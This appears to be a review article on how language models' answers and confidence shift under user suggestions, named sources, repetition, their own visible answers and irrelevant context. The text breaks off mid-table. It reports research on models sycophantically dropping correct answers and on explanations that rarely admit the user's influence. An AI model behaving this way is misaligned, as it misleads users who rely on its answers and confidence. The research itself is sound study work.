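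A better confidence estimate may still be useful because people can't easily tell when a user's suggestion has influenced an answer. Only 1.5% of the explanations that Sicilia and colleagues examined mentioned the user's suggestion. Human raters found explanations written after a wrong suggestion about as convincing as those written without one.

### Changed answers and changed confidence

These experiments are often cited together, but they measure different things:

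| Study | Effect of the user's claim recorded as |
|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Changed answers |
| Shapira and colleagues, commercial models | Changed answers |
| Shapira and colleagues, open models | Changed answers and token confidence |
| Mytsyk and colleagues | Changed answers |
| Atwell and colleagues | Stated confidence |
| Sicilia and colleagues | Accuracy, and how well token or stated confidence predicts it |

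Guo and colleagues measured confidence only before the suggestion. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) notes that this is typical, since earlier studies mainly used uncertainty to predict changes of answer. Those studies therefore reveal little about whether a user's claim can make a model unsure of a correct answer. A model that becomes unsure without adopting the user's mistake is still less useful to anyone who relies on its confidence.

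The reported effects differ widely between the two measures of confidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a user's wrong claim multiplied the odds of the named answer by about 270, measured by token probabilities. In GPT-4o mini, a user's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.5, measured by stated confidence. The models and questions also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the measure. None of these studies reports how far the same claim moved both measures on the same questions.

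## Experiments on named sources, majorities and repetition

People often tell a chatbot what a newspaper, a specialist, a group of colleagues or another chatbot has said. Researchers have varied whom a prompt credits with an answer, how many people it credits and how often it repeats the answer. A model should give each of these cues weight only as far as it predicts which answer is right. Researchers can easily check this in an experiment because they decide how often the cue points to the right answer. The model usually gets one question at a time, so it can't work out how often that is. If a label such as "expert" was right half the time, it carried no information in the experiment, but a model that gave it weight may still have applied a sensible expectation about experts.

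### Invented sources for invented facts

When a model already knows a fact, its response to a source depends on both its own knowledge and the weight it gives the source. Schuster and colleagues avoided this by inventing the facts. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities and changed one attribute at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Without source information, models chose the changed value 49% to 54% of the time, so the two facts in a pair were about equally plausible. The researchers also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

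One pair concerns the date of birth of a woman called Sarah Kim. Table A gives 15 October 1986, table B gives 14 August 1987, and the rest of the two tables is identical. The model has to answer A or B. Suppose that with no sources named, a model puts 0.54 on "A", 0.36 on "B" and the rest on other tokens. Dividing by the total of 0.90 gives A 60%. The researchers then credit table A to the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and mark table B "No source available". If A now gets 85%, then:

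source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources) = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25

The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for one of the dates or positions. Schuster and colleagues also ran each pair with the tables in reverse order. If the shift in reverse order is 35 points, the average across both orders for this pair is 30.

All 13 models shifted towards a fact with a source when the other had none. When both facts had sources, government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers and then individuals, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

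Neither date was true, so these sources had no record of accuracy, but the type of source is still informative because a civil registry exists to record dates of birth. If registries are right 95% of the time on such questions and social media users 70%, then when they disagree the odds on the registry's date are (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.70), or about 8 to 1, and confidence in it should be 89%. Gemma 3 4B favoured agencies over social media users by only 3.4 points on average, which would be appropriate if the two were almost equally accurate. Part of the reason may be that many models strongly prefer one position, which reduces the effect a source can have.

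A model's answer about a source's credibility is a poor guide to the weight it gives that source. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, in 195 combinations of model and comparison. In 139 of them, the answer favoured the same source that the model had favoured when resolving conflicts, but more strongly. In 38, the answer favoured the other source.

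### A majority compared with a repeated table

The researchers then presented conflicting versions from a government agency and a social media user, and added support for the user's version in three ways. The table shows the average effect of each addition across all 13 models.

| Added support for the user's version | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| An identical second table, credited to a different user | 33.9 |
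| A second user's name in the heading of the first table | 6.2 |
| The same table again, credited to the same user | 30.0 |

The top two rows both report that two users agree, so they should have the same effect. With the accuracies assumed above, and users who make mistakes independently, a second user should raise confidence in their version from 11% to 22%. The shift of 6.2 points is closer to this 11-point rise than the shift of 33.9. The bottom row only repeats the text, which adds no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1), yet it moved the models almost as far as a real second source in a separate table. Nearly all of the apparent majority effect therefore came from the extra copy of the text. With the copy present, every model favoured the user's version over the agency's. The models also generally favoured a repeated table with no source over a single table that had one.

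The researchers asked models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This warning appropriately weakened the effect of copies more than the effect of a second user, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise:

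loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student; no repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without the repeat, student with it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the teacher and student give A and B the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The first term preserves the model's preferences among sources. The second trains the student to answer a prompt containing a repeated table the way the teacher answers the same prompt without the repeat. The training used newspapers and named people as sources, and the tests used agencies and social media users.

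The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest cut was in conflicts between an agency and an unsourced table, where the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, but the preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5. In conflicts between an agency and social media users, the effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1. Schuster and colleagues tried the method only on this one small model. The training examples contained only copies, so it is unclear whether the student would still give full weight to a second table that reported a separate measurement.

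### Assertions with no named speaker

Experiments on conformity usually show a model several people giving the same wrong answer, so the model sees both speakers and repeated text. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the speakers. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from seven datasets, read an inserted block of text and answered again. In the main conditions, the block had six lines asserting the wrong option that the model had rated most probable.

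| Inserted text | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "Person 1: The answer is B", and so on | 57.4% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Named peers with conversational wording | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Hu and Qu conclude that only the part above 66.5% can count as social influence. That leaves 13 percentage points for the expert panel, and 2 in a version where the models wrote free answers without seeing the options.

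However, a model could take a line without a named speaker for the user's own view. This would explain why "Person 1" had less effect than no name, since Shapira and colleagues also found that strangers had slightly less influence than users. It would not explain why the same lines still had an effect when Hu and Qu introduced them as an unrelated random string. In two of the models, they overturned 52% of right answers, compared with 97% for the bare assertion. A random string carries no information about the answer, so the models were wrong to change their answers because of it.

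In the same two models, one bare line overturned 92% of right answers and six copies overturned 75%. One named speaker overturned 51% and six different speakers overturned 63%. Extra speakers therefore added influence, as they should, while extra copies reduced it. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like a disturbance. Schuster and colleagues found that copies added influence, but their repeated table competed with a conflicting table, and their models had no knowledge of the facts. The rates also depend heavily on format. Six bare lines overturned 97% of right answers in one of Hu and Qu's tests and 75% in another, with the same models and datasets.

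Persuasion does not explain every case in which a model gave up a correct answer. When the six bare lines asserted the right answer, models that had already given it still abandoned it in 25.7% of cases, more than twice as often as after a request to double-check.

Compared with the bare assertion, the expert panel raised the switch rate by about a fifth, but it raised the average token probability shifted to the wrong option from 21 to 37 percentage points. When a right answer became wrong, the new answer had an average probability of 92%. In those cases, the asserted option rose from about 6% to 85%, which multiplies its odds by roughly 90. On a four-option question, a source that is right 97% of the time would justify a change that large, although the average covers only the answers that changed. Even when initial confidence was above 99%, the bare assertion overturned between 52% and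 70% of right answers.

### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested whether a source's label sways models regardless of its accuracy. They gave four models yes-or-no questions with a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." Other versions attributed the answer to friends or other language models. Each type of source was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had endorsed it.

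| Questions | Experts | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Advice attributed to friends had about the same effect as advice attributed to other models. With no advice, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Advice attributed to nine other models raised that error rate by only about 5 percentage points, while advice attributed to nine experts raised it by about 25.

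Bajaj and Tiganj also measured token probabilities in Llama 3.3 70B on the reading questions. Nine mistaken experts multiplied the odds of their answer by about 2,900 (a log-odds shift of 7.97), nine other models by about 40 (3.70) and nine friends by about 10 (2.31). In the experiment, the correct factor was 1 for all three. But Llama had no way to infer this, and nine independent experts would justify a factor of 2,900 if each were right 71% of the time. The low weight on other models is harder to defend, because the four models tested were right 88% to 90% of the time on these questions. A similar model's answer would therefore be good evidence, though models may share mistakes.

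In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) chose a wrong option at random for each question and attached different labels to it. They used 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages and told the models to answer with a letter, without reasoning. The table gives the share of initially right answers that changed to the chosen wrong option.

| Model | Majority | Another AI | Expert | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% | Source right 90% |
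|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.1% | 7.0% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9% | 1.3% | 37.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1% | 11.1% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.4% | 18.1% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Across all four models, the models changed 41.1% of their right answers when the prompt cited one expert and 12.5% when it cited "most people who saw this question". Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how often models switch to the same option by chance, so the smallest figures may be noise. Three of the four models changed right answers more often in the Indian languages than in English. Claude changed 3.8% in English and 24.0% in Tamil, averaged over four labels, though the questions were not translations of one another.

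The models answered 49.9% of questions correctly when an irrelevant sentence replaced the label, 84.9% when an expert endorsed the right option, and 30.0% when an expert endorsed the wrong one. Deferring to experts to this extent would therefore raise accuracy as long as the experts whom users cite are right more than 36% of the time.

The stated percentages are a clearer test because they show how much weight the source deserves. Gemma and Claude responded to them in the right direction. Qwen followed a source with a stated accuracy of 20% as often as one with a stated accuracy of 90%, which is wrong however confident it was in its own answer. GPT-5.4 also barely responded to the percentages. It got only 46% of the questions right by itself, so it should probably have switched to the 90% source's answer more often than it did, unless it had reason to doubt the stated figure.

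The wording of an attribution can matter as much as the kind of source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with free-text answers and then added a note that began "According to the verified source". When the note endorsed a wrong answer, it overturned 45% to 88% of right answers in seven of the models. In most of those seven, it had a larger effect than a user's claim of expertise. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the verified source had the most. A factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9% of answers in the models given that control.

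The experiment paired the word "verified" in the prompt with right and wrong answers equally often, so it carried no information about which answers were right, although it might in a working search system. Gemini 3.1 Pro never followed the wrong notes, but it might have ignored right ones too, since the overturn rate covers only wrong endorsements.

### Consensus combined with authority

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) varied both consensus and authority. Four open models answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The peers all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split, with three right and three choosing different wrong options. In half of the prompts, one peer had a title such as "team leader" or "research director".

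| Peers | Change in answer | No title | One title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Right to wrong | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| All wrong | Right to wrong | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| Split | Wrong to right | 32.7% | 30.4% |
| All right | Wrong to right | 51.5% | 54.0% |

Consensus had much more influence than titles, and a title mattered most when the peers disagreed. Titles should have only a small effect, because being a team leader is weak evidence that someone can solve a logic puzzle. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. Unanimous wrong peers overturned 95.5% of Qwen2.5 7B's right answers but only 18.4% of Gemma 2 9B's. Gemma also accepted just 5% of corrections when its peers were unanimous and right, so it was not a better judge of advice.

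The paper's title comes from comparing unanimous peers with split ones. Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful ones by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues suggest that the questions a model first gets wrong are harder and that peers who give no reasons cannot teach it the solution. The baseline probably explains much of the gap as well. In the split condition, the right answer already leads by three votes to one. Making everyone right adds four votes to that lead, while making everyone wrong shifts it by eight, from two ahead to six behind.

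Hu and Qu's experiment supports this explanation. It used the same pool of questions and all four models, but its baseline was the neutral request to double-check. Relative to that baseline, the models were about as easy to correct as to mislead. Six bare assertions raised harmful changes by 56.2 points and helpful ones by 55.5. With labels such as "Person 1", the increases were 47.1 and 47.9 points.

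In another test, Qu and colleagues raised the number of peers with titles from one to five. The share of answers that moved to the titled peers' option rose by about 30 percentage points when that option was right and about 28 when it was wrong. The untitled peers always gave the opposing answer, so the number of peers supporting the titled option also rose from one to five. Qu and colleagues attribute the increase to authority, but the size of the majority could account for all of it.

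Stated confidence followed a different pattern from token probability. When models rated their confidence from 1 to 10 after changing an answer, their ratings were slightly lower with unanimous peers than with split ones. In Hu and Qu's study, models that changed a right answer gave the new one an average token probability of 0.92. The prompts differed, but the two results suggest that peer pressure can lead a model to give an answer high probability without raising its stated confidence.

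When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, asking models to reason step by step cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models accept fewer right corrections. Asking them to reflect and revise cut harmful changes to 41.2% and helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off with prompts against sycophancy.

### Authority that seems to backfire

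Authority backfires when crediting a claim to a respected source makes a model less likely to accept it. This can be reasonable. If a prompt says the World Health Organization (WHO) believes that 5G signals sever the bonds in human DNA, the attribution is probably invented. If people invent such attributions more often for false claims than for true ones, the attribution is evidence against the claim (it has a likelihood ratio below 1).

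Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, looked for backfire with 12 health claims and four models. Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale and wrote a counterclaim to its own view. The researchers credited the counterclaim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the WHO, and backed it with one of four kinds of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial. The model then rated the original claim again. Their score is:

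trust elasticity = shift towards the counterclaim / (authority level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4, and a negative score means backfire. Of the 48 averages, each for one model and one claim, only 5 were negative, and the lowest was −0.16. The main text therefore reports no consistent backfire.

The appendix nevertheless describes "authority-driven backfire" on claims in absolute language, such as one that stretching before exercise brings no benefit, but the results it cites show persuasion. The models mostly agreed with these claims at first, so the counterclaims argued against them, and agreement fell as the source became more authoritative. One of the appendix's examples also almost certainly has a mistaken minus sign. It gives Llama 3.3 70B a score of −6 on stretching when a Reddit user cites the pilot study. With that score, Llama's average on the claim could not exceed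 0.88, but the paper's table gives 1.49.

A score of +6 means Llama moved from one end of the scale to the other in response to the weakest source and the weakest evidence. The highest possible average is 1.63, so Llama must have reversed its view almost completely at most other levels too. For this claim, the problem was that Llama failed to distinguish a Reddit user from the WHO.

The division in the formula can also make real shifts look small. A two-point shift caused by the WHO and a randomised trial scores only 0.125. Qi and Lerman call the models immune on clearly false claims because their scores were near zero, but agreement with those claims rose by one to two points when the source was the WHO.

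Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment with friends as sources is closer to a real case. When a friend and another language model disagreed, 60% to 72% of the answers that changed moved away from the friend's answer. But these changes may reflect the influence of the other model's answer rather than a bias against the friend's.

### Repetition and ratings of truth

People rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, a tendency known as the illusory truth effect. Psychologists first demonstrated it in 1977. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, compared 1,000 people with 1,000 simulated participants run on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Participants rated statements such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome" for interest, mood, importance or truth, and later rated a mixture of old and new statements. The researchers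 fitted a line to the average ratings:

rating after exposure = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's rating without exposure, and 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. The tilt was negative in both, so exposure raised ratings less for statements that already seemed true. Ratings of interest, mood and importance did not rise, which suggests that exposure affected belief and not just general liking. The effect disappeared when participants had rated the statement for truth at first exposure.

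The result does not hold for newer models in general. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused Griffin and colleagues' 100 statements in a simulated social network. A model read five news feeds of four posts each and chose whether to comment, share or do nothing. One statement appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the model rated repeated statements than new ones.

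| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues find an illusory truth effect in Gemma because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. In Qwen, importance ratings rose more than truth ratings, so they attribute the increases to mere exposure, a general rise in ratings of anything familiar. Llama showed a very small truth effect and lower ratings on everything else. In GPT-5 nano, the change in truth ratings was not statistically significant, and repeated statements were rated less interesting.

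Every statement served as both a repeated and a new one, so repetition carried no information about truth, and GPT-5 nano responded correctly. The distinction between Gemma and Qwen matters little to anyone who relies on the truth ratings, since both models' ratings rose by about a point. The design can't show that repetition caused the increase. It compared five exposures with none, so a single exposure might have had as much effect, and the models may have responded to their own earlier comments on the post. Differences between the feeds of surrounding posts accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between statements. Repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together explained 6%.

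### What invented facts and forced choices leave out

A model starts at about even odds on invented facts, where evidence moves probabilities the most. Evidence strong enough to move a model from 50% to 80% should, when it counts against an answer held at 99%, lower that answer only to 96%. Shifts of 30 points in Schuster and colleagues' experiment therefore do not predict similar shifts on familiar facts. But knowledge may protect a model less than this calculation suggests, because Hu and Qu's bare assertions overturned most answers held above 99%.

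Because the facts were equally plausible, a model also could not judge a claim by its content. The newspapers were invented, so they had no record on any topic, whereas Schuster and colleagues point out that NASA has special authority on the moon landing. They put all the facts in tables to exclude differences of style, and they worked only in English. Their copies were exact, so a system could have deleted them. Real duplicates are usually reworded, but rewording made little difference in Hu and Qu's test, where paraphrased assertions overturned 65.9% of right answers and identical ones 66.5%.

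When two unsourced tables disagree, the best response is to say that the question can't be answered, but a forced choice doesn't allow that. When Schuster and colleagues added that option, 11 of the 13 models still produced the same ranking of sources. With no sources named, only Qwen2.5 32B put more than half of its probability on the new option, and seven models put 3% or less on it. The forced choice had therefore hidden a separate failure, which is that most of these models favoured one of the two dates with no basis for choosing between them.

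## Experiments on the model's own answer, instructions and irrelevant text

Claims about the answer from users, experts or majorities may each deserve some weight. Much of a typical prompt, though, consists of the model's earlier replies, directions about length or tone, and text left over from other tasks. Little of this is evidence about the answer, so it usually shouldn't change the model's confidence.

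However, the measurements are harder to interpret. An instruction to answer in one word makes one-word answers more probable, so token confidence in "tin" can rise even if the model is no surer that tin melts first. Higher token confidence may reflect a change in belief, or only a change in how likely the model is to use certain words.

### Showing a model its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt included advice attributed to another language model and stated how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half of the prompts the model could see its first answer, and in the other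 half "xx" replaced it, which couldn't be done with people because they remember what they have just said.

The researchers tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations. They measured token confidence in the model's first choice before and after the advice, even if the model later chose another option, and compared the result with the value given by Bayes' rule. The table shows errors in percentage points, and a positive error means that confidence ended too high.

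| Advice | Answers changed, first answer hidden | Answers changed, first answer visible | Error in confidence, hidden | Error in confidence, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Opposes | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30.0 | +8.6 |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence by 21 points, although the answer added no evidence. It also reduced how often the model changed its answer from 32.5% to 13.1%, mostly because the model was less likely to follow opposing advice. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, confidence barely changed, so asking twice did not distort it.

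When the model could see its answer and the advice opposed it, its confidence ended only 8.6 points too high. The error was small because two large errors partly cancelled. The visible answer raised confidence more than the model's overreaction to the advice lowered it.

**Copying and authorship.** A model might repeat a visible answer without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was not simply copying whatever answer it saw. A visible answer could still have a weaker influence, which the model can overcome when it is certain but may not when it is unsure.

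To test that possibility, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. The model then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a reliable difference. The effect therefore depended on the model treating the visible answer as its own. The model should do the opposite, usually giving some weight to another model's answer but none to its own.

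Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether models simply favor text in the context over knowledge from training. They listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so the context contained all the information the model needed. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2% of cases) than when it could not (33.2%).

The 21-point rise may partly be an artefact of rescaling. The researchers rescaled the token probabilities to match accuracy on the first prompt, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that a correction fitted under one prompt does not carry over to another. The drop in changed answers does not depend on the rescaling, so the visible answer did affect the model's choices.

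OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. The available probabilities showed that GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, so the researchers could not test it further. All of these models are at least a year and a half old, and the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, from 2026, found that chat models state higher confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents it as the user's.

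### Too much weight on disagreement

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far. The adviser in the earlier example is right 70% of the time, so opposing advice from them should lower a model's confidence from 75% to 56%. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to 27%, which would be correct if the adviser were right 89% of the time.

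A model that overreacts to disagreement but not to agreement will lose confidence on average each time it receives advice, which breaks the martingale property.

When an adviser disagrees, the model should change its answer only if its confidence in that answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so the confidence level at which it changed its answers also shows that it overreacted.

| Stated accuracy of opposing adviser | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which it switched more often than not |
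|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The model usually reversed answers it held with 70% confidence on the advice of an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. It gave more weight to advisers with higher stated accuracy, but too much weight at every level. Above the thresholds in the last column, it abruptly stopped changing its answers.

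Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain these results, because a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement, and its own answer should not make it stubborn. The first argument is weaker, because a deferential model has nothing to concede when an adviser agrees, so its deference could show up mainly when the adviser disagrees. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may still have contributed, and that comparing models with and without such training would test this.

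To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, they fitted a statistical model to four-option factual questions, using the starting confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible. The statistical model also closely predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of mind on school mathematics problems, though they had not fitted it to those problems.

### Answers that the researcher supplies

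In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model had information identifying its own answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested models without that information. The researchers put an answer where the model's guess belonged and let the model state only a probability. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions.

On questions that a model had got wrong, it was 4.4 points more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer, and about as confident in it as in the right answer. The prompt didn't say who had written the answer, so the researchers note that this preference may reflect the model's beliefs rather than a bias towards its own output. A model that believes lead melts first should be more confident in "lead" than in "zinc".

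Stated confidence depended little on the answer, which is more worrying. The models gave the right answer only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one. The two got the same figure in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got a higher one in 22%. Stated confidence was low for absurd answers, averaging 18% when the researchers supplied the answer to a different question.

The wording of the answer affected the models' stated confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. Supplying the standard form instead of the first listed alternative raised stated confidence by 11.4 points, although both were correct. The standard form matched the wording of the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, and the alternative in 18%. Familiar wording therefore seems to raise stated confidence.

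### The model's own reasoning

Models that reason in writing also read what they have already written, and their token confidence in the final answer depends on it. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, a model concluded after reasoning that the answer was 3 inches, when the right answer was 2. Its confidence rose as the reasoning settled on the wrong figure, and ended higher than when it answered without reasoning.

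Confidence also rose with the number of times the final answer appeared in the reasoning, even among wrong answers. To test whether these mentions caused the rise, the researchers replaced each one with a mask and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. They scored how well token confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,900 questions.

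| Text before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Question and image only | 0.498 |
| With reasoning | 0.141 |
| With reasoning, mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 |
| With reasoning, random words masked | 0.210 |

The last three rows use identical answers, so better answers cannot explain the recovery from 0.141 to 0.475. The recovery shows that the unmasked reading had largely measured whether the answer matched the reasoning. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning did not cause the problem. However, masking random words made the ranking much worse on visual mathematics problems, probably because it removed steps that the solution needed.

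After the model reasoned, agreement among its samples still helped identify which answers were right. On the mathematics problems, reasoning lowered the ranking score of token confidence from 0.432 to 0.219 but raised that of agreement among ten samples from 0.345 to 0.684. This affects how researchers should measure a prompt's influence. Suppose a user's remark makes a model conclude "lead" in four samples out of ten instead of one. If every sample ends with 99% token confidence in its own conclusion, the remark's effect will show up in the agreement among samples but not in token confidence.

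**Phrases that predict confidence.** Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for phrases in models' written reasoning that go with high or low confidence. Nine models reasoned through 21,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers appended "So, the answer is" to the reasoning and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They predicted that probability from the frequency of every phrase of one to five words, using LASSO, the same technique ContextCite uses to pick out sentences.

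Ozaki and colleagues found no phrase with a consistent effect on confidence across models. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama, "wait" and "hmm" predicted higher confidence, while "perhaps" and "mistake" predicted lower confidence. "Correct" predicted higher confidence in Nvidia's Nemotron but lower confidence in Microsoft's Phi-4.

Many of these phrases probably indicate the kind of question or how the work went. "Km upstream" predicted low confidence in one model, presumably because it occurs in word problems about boats, which the model found hard. "Really stuck" also predicted low confidence, as it should if the model had failed to find an answer.

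To test for causation, the researchers told each model to avoid the five phrases that most strongly predicted high confidence. ECE fell in seven of the nine models. They conclude that the phrases contribute to overconfidence. However, telling the models to use the phrases also lowered ECE in five of the nine. If the phrases caused overconfidence, using them more should have raised it.

Some of the improvements also came with a large drop in accuracy. Telling the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 to avoid the phrases cut its ECE from 0.245 to 0.079, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, about the level of guessing. The instruction evidently disrupted the model's reasoning, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the phrases. Replacing a phrase in otherwise identical reasoning, as Welch and colleagues did with the answer, would be a better test.

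### Irrelevant text

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) measured how models solve problems when unrelated material comes first. With 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash changed less, with accuracy falling from 82.8% to 80.3%. Mathematical lemmas had much the same effect as Shakespeare in the two models tested with both.

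The models were not confused about the task. In their reasoning, they either ignored the plays or briefly dismissed them as irrelevant. They took almost as long as before to find a first candidate answer, but then did much less checking.

To see whether confidence was involved, the researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had already written, removed the last 64 tokens and asked the model to rate its partial solution with one of ten labels. They repeated this with different text before the problem. The table shows how often the model chose the top label, "Almost certain".

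| Reasoning written with | Problem alone | 128 irrelevant tokens | 16,000 irrelevant tokens | An earlier unrelated exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Long irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |

The reasoning is identical within each row, so only the surrounding text can explain the differences. The irrelevant text also made the ratings less informative. When the model saw only the problem and the reasoning, it rated reasoning written under distraction 21 points lower than reasoning written without it, which is sensible because the former contained fewer checks. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens present, the difference shrank to 5 points.

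Average confidence changed less than these percentages did. The model nearly always chose one of the top two labels, which stand for 80–90% and 90–100%. If the other ratings were all one label lower, increasing the share of "Almost certain" ratings from 62.0% to 90.4% raises average confidence by less than 3 points. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model usually chose 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which raises the average by about 0.05 points.

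The irrelevant text affected the model's behaviour more than its stated confidence. When the researchers let the model continue from the same unfinished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with the problem alone and 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens added. It also wrote "wait" half as often with the added text. A small rise in stated confidence may accompany a real change in when the model stops reasoning, although the experiment does not show that one causes the other.

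Rodionov and colleagues also added "Wait, let's check everything again" to solutions written with Shakespeare's plays in the context. Gemma 4 31B then reached 68.3% accuracy when the plays stayed and 71.8% when the researchers removed them. Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.5% and 69.3%, respectively. Demanding maximum effort in the prompt lengthened the reasoning a little, but most of the shortening remained.

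Further training on prompts with irrelevant text restored the length of a small model's reasoning, but not all of its accuracy. The researchers did not test whether this training also corrected confidence. They measured confidence in only one model, on one set of problems, and found that irrelevant text could raise its stated confidence in the same reasoning. They did not compare confidence with accuracy, so it is unknown whether the higher or the lower rating was better calibrated.

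### The same answer after different instructions

The largest change in token confidence came from instructions that contain no information about the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Average token confidence in the answer was 0.149 when the prompt contained just the question and 0.732 when it contained the instructions that had originally produced the answer.

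The researchers changed the prompt in steps. The table gives averages over the five models and four sets of questions.

| Text before the answer | Token confidence | AUROC |
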